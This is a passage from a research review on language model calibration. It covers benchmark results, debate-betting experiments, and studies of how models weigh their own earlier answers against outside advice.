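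The two Claude reasoning models are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only one response with strong signs of exposure and 692 with none. In those 692, its confidence averaged 52.7% and its score 54.3%. In GPT-4o's 706 responses with no signs of exposure, confidence averaged 59.6% and the score 54.5%, and overconfidence rose with difficulty more than three times as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7's. At least one reasoning model was therefore well calibrated without obvious help from the tables, and the hard-easy effect persisted among responses with no sign of exposure. However, LifeEval tests only one, rather unusual kind of question, and calibration on it may depend on a familiarity with statistics that doesn't help elsewhere.

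### Private questions and newer models

Unpublished questions guard more directly against memorisation. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask where objects end up after several movements, mathematics questions require precise calculation, and word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. "Unknowable" questions ask about such things as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

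| Selected results | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
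| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The two best models had almost the same Brier score as the human tester, and the weakest did far worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model released at about the same time, was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. Its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. Its Brier score is what a model with 55% accuracy would get by claiming 90% confidence in every answer.

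ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline of 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence. This comparison is harsher than it looks. A model that is right 58% of the time and always reports 58% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. Random guessing gets a better score because it is easier to predict failure three times out of four than to predict the outcome of something close to a coin toss. A score above 0.1875 can therefore reflect poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. ECE is the better guide here, and it shows that Claude Sonnet 4 was substantially miscalibrated and Flash-Lite twice as badly.

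The three GPT-5 rows compare different amounts of reasoning in a single model. Accuracy barely changed, but the Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, with no further gain at the high setting. Each setting's scores varied by roughly 0.01 between runs, so the improvement is modest and somewhat uncertain. The gap between reasoning and chat models on LifeEval was much larger, which suggests that other differences between those models contributed to it.

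The researchers replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction and so makes some models look better calibrated than they are. Most refusals came from models declining to quote copyrighted books, and GPT-5 Nano refused almost 19% of all questions. Excluding refusals would have caused a different distortion, since a model could then avoid a penalty by refusing questions it found difficult.

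The human result comes from one volunteer who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. It shows that a person can be well calibrated on these questions, but it is weak evidence about people in general. The label "unknowable" is also doubtful. The volunteer got 28% of those questions right, about what guessing would give, but many models reported 25% confidence and were right much more often than that. Presumably some options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

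*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested newer models on a much narrower task in July 2026. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and report their confidence. The youngest student had written the most formal answer and the oldest had written about hockey tickets, so the usual stylistic clues were misleading.

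The table gives accuracy and confidence when the models saw the answers without any background. The correlation between confidence and being right also uses results from three versions of the task in which the background or instructions changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
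| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The least accurate model was the most confident, and only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when right. Three models were significantly more confident when wrong, so a user who trusted their more confident answers on this task would have done worse than one who ignored confidence.

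However, the study is weak evidence about calibration because its 3,225 scored responses all concern the same three texts. A model asked the same question hundreds of times tends to be nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which does not show whether its confidence would suit a wide range of similar questions. Claude Fable 5's 67% confidence may be reasonable for guessing a stranger's age from a paragraph, even though it was right 94% of the time about these strangers. The negative correlations are weak evidence for the same reason. If formal writing usually indicates an older writer, a model that relies on this clue should be more confident when the clue is strong. On texts chosen to contradict the clue, it will then be most confident when it is wrong. Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against treating its accuracy figures as general rates.

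The study shows that high confidence on a misleading task is not inevitable. GPT-4o was right 25% of the time at 86% confidence, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same developer two years later, was right 63% of the time at 64% confidence. The newer model also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes with the explanation that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous text. DeepSeek V4, which is just as recent, never declined.

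### Adding options and asking for every probability

The form of a question can change the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, even when the model stays the same. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave nine models factual questions from three datasets in two forms, one with the question alone and one that also listed the right answer among several wrong ones.

Calibration generally improved when the options were present, and the accuracy and ECE figures suggest that this was mostly because accuracy rose while confidence changed little. Guessing alone accounts for some rise in accuracy. A model that can answer 40% of the questions unaided and guesses the rest at random among four options will be right 55% of the time. If it reports 80% confidence both with and without the options, its overconfidence falls from 40 points to 25, although it has become no better at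 estimating its own accuracy. Chhikara's experiment therefore removes a part of the gap between confidence and accuracy that comes from the difficulty of recalling an answer unaided. Multiple-choice tests can also understate how overconfident a model would be in ordinary use, where no options are supplied.

Models seem to be less confident when asked for a probability for every option instead of only for their chosen answer. Lee tried this with the three students' texts, having the models divide 100% among the three possible writers of each text. Lee reports the entropy of the results, which measures how evenly the probability is spread and ranges from 0 to 1.58 bits for three options.

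GPT-4o's average entropy was 1.34 bits, which means it put at most about 62% on its preferred option on average. Its average confidence under the ordinary request was 86%, which would allow an entropy of at most 0.72 bits. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4 gives at most 73%, compared with 88% under the ordinary request. The change of format therefore lowered GPT-4o's confidence by at least 24 points and DeepSeek V4's by at least 15. DeepSeek V4 was still overconfident, because the preferred option out of three must have at least 33% and its preferred option was right only 18% of the time.

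Three texts are too few to estimate how large this effect is in general, but its direction fits the results of Michael and colleagues, who found underconfidence on two of the three sets where models had to rate every option.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

A model that has just produced an answer may report high confidence because of what it has written. To test this, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without having it answer any. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt.

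The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the expert ones came from GPQA, which specialists wrote. The most informative comparison is with a quiz-like request, in which the model answers the same ten questions before estimating how many it got right. Both requests ask for a score out of ten, so they differ mainly in whether the model answers first. The table gives the average ECE, in points, over the nine combinations of subject and level.

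| Model | Answer with a confidence figure | Answer ten, then estimate the score | Estimate the score without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the results for each subject. The paper appears to have swapped Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o in its summary column. The 58% reduction in error that the text attributes to GPT-4o is Claude's, and GPT-4o's error fell by 43% compared with the ordinary request.

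The improvement was greatest on expert questions, where overconfidence was worst. On easy questions, the method could make calibration worse. Llama 3 and Claude 3 answered about 90% of the college biology questions correctly, but their ECE rose from 5 and 8 points to 17 because their predicted scores were now too low. For these two models, leaving out the answers mainly lowered confidence at every difficulty level and did little to make it vary with difficulty. GPT-4o's confidence became more sensitive to difficulty, though still not sensitive enough.

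In an additional test, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. When GPT-4o answered first, it estimated its accuracy at 78%, but it got only 36% right. When it estimated without answering, its estimate was only 25%, so 42 points of overconfidence became 11 points of underconfidence. On 100 easier questions from another dataset, where its accuracy was 74%, the estimate changed only from 78% to 75%.

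Much of the overconfidence on hard questions therefore depends on the model producing answers before it judges them. But the two requests measure slightly different things. An estimate made in advance concerns the model's ability on a group of questions, so a user cannot use it to decide which of the ten answers to check. It also cannot reflect anything the model discovers while working on a problem, such as an argument that turns out to fail.

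### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

Models may also be too confident in an answer because it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented the same answers to a model in two ways, either as the model's own reply to the question or in a user message containing both the question and the answer. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

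The main experiment used MMLU questions and six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers measured confidence from the probability of the word "true", from a stated percentage, and from a choice among seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". They later repeated the test on GPT-5.2 and on other questions, including school mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and MMLU questions without answer options. The table gives the average rise in confidence, in points, when the answer was presented as the model's own.

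| Test | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K, six models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, six models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU without options, six models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |

The rise varied widely between models. On MMLU with stated percentages, it was under 2 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model. A tendency to flatter the user would produce the opposite effect, since it should lead a model to rate the user's answers more highly than its own.

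The prompts for stated confidence differed in more than attribution. One referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", and they introduced the question differently. Some of the effect may come from these details, which makes the cause less certain. This makes little practical difference, because anyone can present an answer as the user's and get the lower figure.

It is also debatable how much of the effect is a bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly assumes it would only have given an answer it was confident in. That assumption would often be sensible. If a model gets 75% of such questions right, its choice of an option is evidence for that option, at least if it cannot fully repeat the reasoning behind the choice. In the main experiment, though, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer. At least three of the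 four were wrong, and in most cases the model would not have chosen the option attributed to it.

Because exactly one of the four options is correct, confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When they were presented as the user's, the totals ranged from about 135% to 243%. Attributing the answers to the user thus removed roughly a third to two thirds of the excess, but the models were still overconfident.

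These reductions do not apply directly to ordinary question-answering, where a model rates only the answer it prefers. Subtracting 18 points from the 9-point gap that Michael and colleagues found would therefore not show that models are underconfident. The reductions apply most clearly to their HaluEval results, because that prompt also attributed supplied answers to the model, and half of those answers were wrong. Some of the 17 points of overconfidence on that set could well disappear if the prompt presented the answers as the user's.

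### Comparing people and models on all three forms

Almost all of these experiments measure confidence in single answers, which cannot separate overestimation from overprecision and cannot detect overplacement. Xu and colleagues tried to measure overplacement by asking models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Confidence was higher in the expert role and lower in the layman role, although accuracy was about the same in each. The experiment doesn't show how a model ranks itself against others, because the same model played every role.

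Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on difficult tasks while believing they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. Language models might show the same pattern.

Don Moore, one of the researchers behind LifeEval, has designed two direct comparisons of people and models. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) measures overprecision by asking for a whole distribution of beliefs instead of a single probability. It uses the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a distribution's values from its centre. If a respondent's distribution has a mean absolute deviation of 5 years and the true distribution's is 10 years, the respondent is too certain, wherever their distribution is centred.

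The other study covers all three forms. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as on the television show *Family Feud*. They then estimated how well they and others had done. The platform, which collects researchers' predictions of study results, accepted forecasts for this study until 30 November 2026. Moore does not appear to have published the results by early December.

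## Debates in which only one side can win

A model that bets on winning a debate is comparing itself with an opponent, so its bets can reveal overplacement, which tests of single answers cannot detect. Debates also avoid the usual doubts about difficult questions and faulty answer keys. Exactly one side wins, so calibrated estimates from both sides average 50% whatever the subject. Prasad and Nguyen tested ten language models that were current in spring 2025. The models debated six policy motions, and each model bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory after each of its three speeches. The study ran 60 debates in each of four conditions.

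### One debate from start to finish

Suppose model A argues for the motion (Proposition) and model B argues against it (Opposition). Both write opening speeches knowing only the motion and their side. Each then makes its first bet. A has read only its own opening, so its bet can reflect how strong its case seems and how easy its side is to argue, but not what B wrote.

The models then read each other's openings and write rebuttals, and each bets again before it sees the other's rebuttal. The closing speeches work the same way. AI judges then choose the winner.

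| Bet | Speeches the model has seen | Speech it has not seen |
|---|---|---|
| After the opening | Its own opening | The opponent's opening |
| After the rebuttal | Both openings and its own rebuttal | The opponent's rebuttal |
| After the closing | Both openings, both rebuttals and its own closing | The opponent's closing |

A and B never have the same information when they bet, because each has just written a speech that the other has not read. But the number of speeches they have both read grows from zero at the first bet to four at the last, so they should have less and less reason to both be confident of winning the same debate. Each model also bets right after its own speech, before the opponent has answered it, and a careful debater would allow for that answer when betting.

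### What the models bet

In the first condition, different models debated each other, and in the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. In one of those three, Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they let the two sides see each other's bets.

| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Rise (points) | Debates where both sides exceeded 75% |
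|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.4 | 61.7% |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 | 35.0% |
| Identical models, told their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 | 0% |
| Identical models, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 10.7 | 33.3% |

When different models debated each other, their overconfidence rose from about 23 points at the opening to 33 at the close. When identical models debated, it rose from 14 points to 25.

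Debates between identical models are the cleaner test, because a model has no advantage in debating skill over its own copy. Against a different model, high confidence can be justified. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), OpenAI's o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 76% of their debates, so a bet of 76% by o3 against that opponent would be well calibrated.

The copies may still have unequal chances, because one side of a motion can be easier to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also found that models argue more persuasively for the side they already favour. But both copies start with the same opinions, so if one has good reason to raise its bet because it was assigned the better side, the other has equally good reason to lower its own.

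### When both sides claim 75%

Each side bets before reading the other's latest speech, and by the counting argument given earlier, calibrated rivals can both claim at least a 75% chance of winning in up to a third of their debates. Prasad and Nguyen, however, treat such a debate as a logical impossibility.

If both sides were calibrated, they would both exceed 75% confidence in at most 20 of 60 debates on average. Both did so in 37 of the 60 debates between different models, 21 of the 60 between identical models, and 20 of the 60 with public bets. Only the first count is clearly too high for calibrated debaters. Even if they averaged 20, they would reach 37 by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 60 independent debates. The real debates were not fully independent, since they shared ten models and six motions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large excess.

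Counting the debates in which both sides bet above 75% is a weak test of overconfidence. In debates between identical models, the average closing bet was 25 points too high, yet both sides exceeded 75% barely more often than calibrated rivals could. Calibrated rivals who often exceed 75% together must make very low bets in other debates, which the average includes but the count leaves out.

### The averages and the rise

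An average above 50% is stronger evidence of overconfidence because it doesn't depend on what each side knows and chance has little effect on it. Even in the extreme arrangement described earlier, where calibrated rivals both claim 75% as often as calibration allows, the average over 60 independent debates would typically differ from 50% by only about 2.3 points. The averages for identical models were 14 and 25 points above 50%.

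The average bet rose by 7 to 11 points during the debate in every condition, which is separate evidence about how models revise their confidence. By the martingale property, a debater should not be able to predict that it will become more confident. The average change across both sides should also be zero, because if A's rebuttal is better than B's, A should gain what B loses. A prompt that added 15 points to every bet would explain a high average but not this rise, and random noise in the bets would cancel out.

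The rise in bets does not necessarily show belief entrenchment. Models told that their chance of winning was 50% initially favoured neither side on average, but their bets still rose, which looks more like a general drift towards their own side. The regression test described earlier could distinguish entrenchment from drift.

The timing of the bets may contribute to the overconfidence. A model always bets before its opponent has answered its latest speech, and models tend to rate an answer more highly when the prompt presents it as their own. If a model ignored the coming reply, its bets could be too high in every round. But they would not obviously grow, because each side has exactly one unanswered speech at every bet. Asking the models to bet again after reading each other's closing speeches would show how much of the overconfidence depends on the timing.

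### Could the prompt explain the high bets?

The word "bet" suggests money, and the amount people bet need not match their estimate of their chance of winning. If a winning bet gains its stake and a losing bet forfeits it, someone with a 60% chance of winning gains 20% of the stake on average, so betting the full 100 maximises the average gain. The payout rule in an appendix to Prasad and Nguyen's paper also rewards high bets, so a model that tried to maximise its payout would have reason to bet more than its estimate of its chance of winning.

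Researchers can choose a payout that rewards honesty instead. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, asked people at debating competitions for probabilities and gave them a chance of winning a cash prize equal to

1 − (R − r/100)²,

where r is the reported probability in percent, and R is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% and reports 60 has a 76% chance of the prize. Reporting 90 would cut that to 67%.

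The betting format alone does not force models to give high numbers, since models told that their chance of winning was 50% opened at 50.0% on average. The format also gives models no obvious reason to raise their bets from speech to speech. It could still account for part of the 14-point excess at the opening, but the experiment cannot measure how much.

The models may have copied their opening figure of 50.0% from the prompt. If so, it is not evidence that they can judge their chances when reminded that the contest is even. But copying cannot explain the closing average of 57.1%. If anything, a number in the prompt should hold later bets near 50%, so the 7-point rise may understate the drift. Prasad and Nguyen found a similar pattern in an additional test with four rounds, where the average bet rose from 49.7% to 58.6%.

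The results for public bets are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about what the models were told. If models had been bluffing to intimidate their opponents, public bets should have been higher than private ones. If they had treated an opponent's high bet as evidence against themselves, as Aumann's theorem requires of rational debaters with a common starting point, public bets should have moved towards 50%. The public and private averages for identical models differ by no more than a point. According to the paper's table of conditions, the models betting publicly were not told that they had a 50% chance of winning, but the prompt printed in an appendix includes this information. If they saw that prompt, their bets should be compared with the private bets of models that were also told 50%. Public betting would then have raised the average opening bet from 50.0% to 63.5%,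 which would be consistent with bluffing.

A bet may also mean something other than a probability. A model might use the scale to grade its own performance, and since both sides can argue well, two bets of 80 would not then conflict. Such grades could also rise as each side adds more good arguments. Prasad and Nguyen report that what models wrote in their private reasoning alongside their bets sometimes didn't match the number. This is some evidence that the bets are not careful estimates, although converting written reasoning into a probability is imprecise. For a user who takes the number as a probability, the error is the same whichever way the model used the scale.

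### The effect of having a side to defend

A model told to argue one side may report high confidence because the role seems to require it. This is the most serious objection to treating the results as evidence about confidence in general. A neutral model asked which side would win might be much better calibrated, and Prasad and Nguyen did not run that comparison.

Being assigned a side can affect how people judge a debate. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, which randomly assigned them to Proposition or Opposition and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Each debater then estimated the probability that Proposition would win most of the other debates on the same motion, a question that excludes confidence in one's own skill. Because the sides were random, any consistent difference between the two groups' answers must come from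 having a side to defend.

Before the debates, people assigned to Proposition gave it a 5.9-point higher chance than people assigned to Opposition did. At the two online competitions, where debaters were also asked after the debate, the difference was 6.9 points before and 7.9 points after, which is not a statistically significant change. The two sides' estimates did not converge, even though the number of opposing arguments debaters could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

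These differences amount to fairly mild overconfidence. A gap of 6.9 points means people gave their own side a 53.5% chance on average, and a gap of 7.9 points means 54%. Identical models' bets rose from 64.1% at the opening to 75.2%. If being assigned a side affected models only as much as it affected these people, it would explain about 4 of the 14 points above 50% at the opening and almost none of the rise. The comparison is imperfect because a model's bet also reflects its opinion of its own performance, and models may adopt a role more fully than people do.

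Rewarding accuracy more heavily did not clearly reduce the human bias. The gap before the debate was about 9 points when the prize was 5 euros and 5 points when it was 50 euros, but this difference could be due to chance. More experienced debaters were as biased on this question as less experienced ones.

Being assigned a side may cause a model's overconfidence, but that does not make its stated confidence accurate. Prasad and Nguyen warn about uses such as legal assistance, where a model may also have a side to defend. The debate results are much weaker evidence of overconfidence when a model answers an ordinary factual question, with no opponent and no side to defend.

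### Unreliable judges and an uneven contest

AI judges may favour fluent speeches, miss errors or prefer one side. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, Opposition won about 70% of the time, which may mean that the motions were easier to oppose or that the judges were biased. Neither possibility affects the main result, because the 50% baseline holds even if the sides are uneven or the judges are biased.

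The imbalance affects the condition in which models were told that their chance was 50%. If Opposition won 70% of those debates too, 50% was the correct average across the two sides but wrong for each side. An Opposition model that raised its bet to 57% would then have moved closer to its actual chance. But Proposition models should have lowered their bets by at least as much, so the rise in the overall average is still a mistake.

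The quality of the judging matters more for discrimination, which is whether models bet more in the debates they deserved to win. If the judges often pick the wrong winner, a debater's bets will look uninformative even if they closely track its performance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the bets were too high on average, but much weaker evidence about whether higher bets went with better debating.

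### How human debaters compare

People also overestimate their chances in debates. Meer and Van Wesep (2007), in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, compared American college debaters' predictions with their results. Prasad and Nguyen give the average human prediction as 65%, close to the 64.1% opening average for identical models and below the 72.9% for different models.

The human predictions were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points. If every prediction had been at least 50%, an average of 65% would have allowed a standard deviation of no more than 23 points, so some people must have expected to lose. Predicting a loss can be useful if the person does tend to lose those debates. When a model bets between 65% and 80% on nearly every debate, its user learns little about which ones it will win, even if its average is no worse than a person's.

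Meer and Van Wesep found that human debaters remained overconfident as they gained experience, but their predictions became more accurate. They were testing a theory that some overconfidence persists because confidence improves performance. Schwardmann and colleagues found some support for this theory, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores. A confident tone might help a model's speeches in the same way, but this would not justify inflating a private bet made after the speech, because that bet cannot persuade anyone.

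### Prompts that reduced the rise

Prasad and Nguyen tried several instructions intended to make models more critical of their own position. The most successful was to consider how they might lose. With this instruction, average confidence rose by 3.05 points during the debate, compared with 11.1 points for identical models without such an instruction. Confidence rose by 5.7 points when models were asked to change perspective, and by 6.7 points when they were told that the opponent was highly skilled.

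It makes sense that asking the model to consider how it could lose would work best. A warning about a skilled opponent gives the model a reason to lower its bet at the start, but no information about the speeches that follow. Considering how it could lose directs the model to weaknesses in its own case, including those the opponent has just exposed. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, since an instruction that mentions losing might also lower the bet without changing the model's assessment.

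To judge whether an instruction has improved calibration, researchers need to check the level of a model's bets as well as how much they rise, since a model that bets 75% after every speech shows no rise but can still be overconfident. They also need to check that the instruction doesn't make the model underconfident when it is clearly winning, which would require debates between unequal opponents.

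*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) later found a similar remedy outside debate. It asked AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, to estimate whether they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model estimated a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to search their finished work for bugs tended to give the best calibration of the methods tested, but did not eliminate overconfidence. Because these tasks have no opponent or assigned side, the result suggests that looking for faults corrects something more general than a debater's bias toward its assigned side.

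### Later debates without a single winner

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Prasad and Nguyen's experiment on newer models by early December 2026, so their figures describe models that are about a year and a half old. Some newer models are close to calibrated on question-answering tests, but nobody knows whether they would also bet sensibly against a copy of themselves.

The closest later test is *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed. Neither model reported confidence below 60%. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against criticism. When its opponent persuaded it to change its answer, it usually reported much higher confidence in the new answer than in the old one.

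These results resemble the rise in confidence in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, but they are weaker evidence of overconfidence. Both models can be right, so both can be highly confident without contradiction. A model that has examined a criticism and found it mistaken may reasonably stay as confident as before, and agreement from a competent partner is a good reason to become more confident. The prompt also told the models to be confident. Discussion also corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had started with a wrong answer at more than 90% confidence.

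*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) uses an answer key to compare confidence with accuracy in debates between copies of one model over whether a source text supported a claim. The copies' second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with being right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, making them overconfident by at least 32 points. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy.

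The strong link between confidence in the two rounds is not itself a mistake. Debate between copies of the same model reading the same text produces little new evidence, and without new evidence a reasoner should keep its confidence unchanged. But the first-round confidence was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. After the debate it was 0.606. On one set of claims, agents that could read the earlier rounds in full were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for agents that could not. The earlier arguments evidently improved the agents' answers, but the agents' confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right.

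## Advice that contradicts the model's first answer

The models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates grew more confident while an opponent argued against them, but in ordinary conversation, users often see a model drop a correct answer as soon as they question it. Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and University College London, produced both behaviours in the same model and compared each with Bayes' rule.

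### Hiding the first answer

The model first answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt repeats the question and introduces another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This fictitious adviser agrees, disagrees or gives no answer. The model then makes its final choice.

The second prompt also contains either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it receives, so with "xx" it has no record of what it chose. The question and the network are the same in both conditions, so the model's knowledge of geography is the same too, and any consistent difference must come from showing the answer. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their answers and confidence ratings.

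The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of display, advice and accuracy. The model got about three quarters of the questions right unaided.

### Correcting the starting confidence

The ideal final confidence depends on how confident the model was at the start, so an inflated starting figure would distort every comparison. Kumaran and colleagues read confidence from token probabilities and corrected it by temperature scaling. The network gives each option a score, x, and temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

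confidence in a = e^(x_a/T) / (e^(x_a/T) + e^(x_b/T)).

The researchers chose a T of 3.3, which minimised ECE on 40,000 separate questions. At that setting, an uncorrected confidence of 99% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 66%. Gemma's uncorrected token probabilities were evidently much too high. The correction removes most of this overconfidence before the experiment begins, so the results show how Gemma's confidence changes but not how overconfident it is in normal use. The correction was imperfect, leaving an ECE of 0.09.

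### The effect of seeing its own answer

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. These averages cover all three kinds of advice, which had very different effects. The table again shows confidence in the option the model chose first.

| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Final confidence minus ideal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
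| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0 |
| None | Shown | 0% | +21 |
| Agrees | Hidden | almost 0% | +5 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | +9 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −30 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39.2% | +9 |

The 12% can be calculated from the other figures in the column and the overall average. These changes come from randomness in the model's sampling and small differences between the prompts.

Without advice, the second prompt contains no new information about the city, so the model's confidence should not change. Confidence stayed the same when the model's first answer was hidden, but when that answer was visible, confidence was 21 points too high and the model never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people.

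The earlier defence of trusting the first answer was that a model may be unable to repeat the reasoning behind it. That defence is weak here because the first answer was a single letter with no working, and Gemma's confidence was already right on average when that answer was hidden.

The researchers tested three other explanations, the first being that the model simply copies whatever answer it sees. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was not simply copying. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, similarly found that an answer's stated author affected its rating, but that in one matched test all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer regardless of the stated author. The bias evidently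 matters most when the model is unsure.

The second explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. To test it, the researchers listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities in the prompt, so that the model could read the facts as well as its own answer. The model still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

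In the third test, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A rational reasoner would give more weight to another model's answer, which is at least a second opinion, than to its own, which repeats what it already believed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the other model's accuracy was also given as unknown in the prompt. But the result agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are less confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's.

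### Too much weight on disagreement

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice left Gemma's confidence in that answer 30 points below the ideal. On average, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. In the earlier example, Bayes' rule lowers confidence from 80% to 63% when the adviser disagrees. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 36%, and the model would switch answers.

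The switching thresholds don't depend on averaging such ratios, which can become very large when the ideal change is tiny. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below a threshold and usually kept its answer if its confidence was above it.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal threshold | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
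| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Kumaran and colleagues point out that Gemma's switching rate drops abruptly at each threshold. An ideal reasoner's rate would too, since it would always switch when its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy and never when it was above. But Gemma's thresholds are 26 to 32 points too high.

Gemma's response to advice with 50% accuracy is the hardest to defend. Such advice is no better than random chance, as the prompt states, so it should change nothing. Yet Gemma was more likely than not to abandon an answer in which it had 75% confidence. The prompt's invitation to change the answer can't explain this, because the same invitation without advice left average confidence unchanged.

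### How one model can be stubborn and deferential

Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate mechanisms: a model's tendency to stand by an answer it can see, and its heightened sensitivity to contradiction. They note that a model that simply deferred to others should give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, but Gemma gave too much weight only to disagreement.

A later study suggests another way to get this asymmetry. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models in more than ten million trials. For a choice between two answers, their equation amounts to

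final odds = (first odds)^w × strength of the advice.

For a rational reasoner, w is 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models, so the models discounted their own beliefs when they were given an outside answer.

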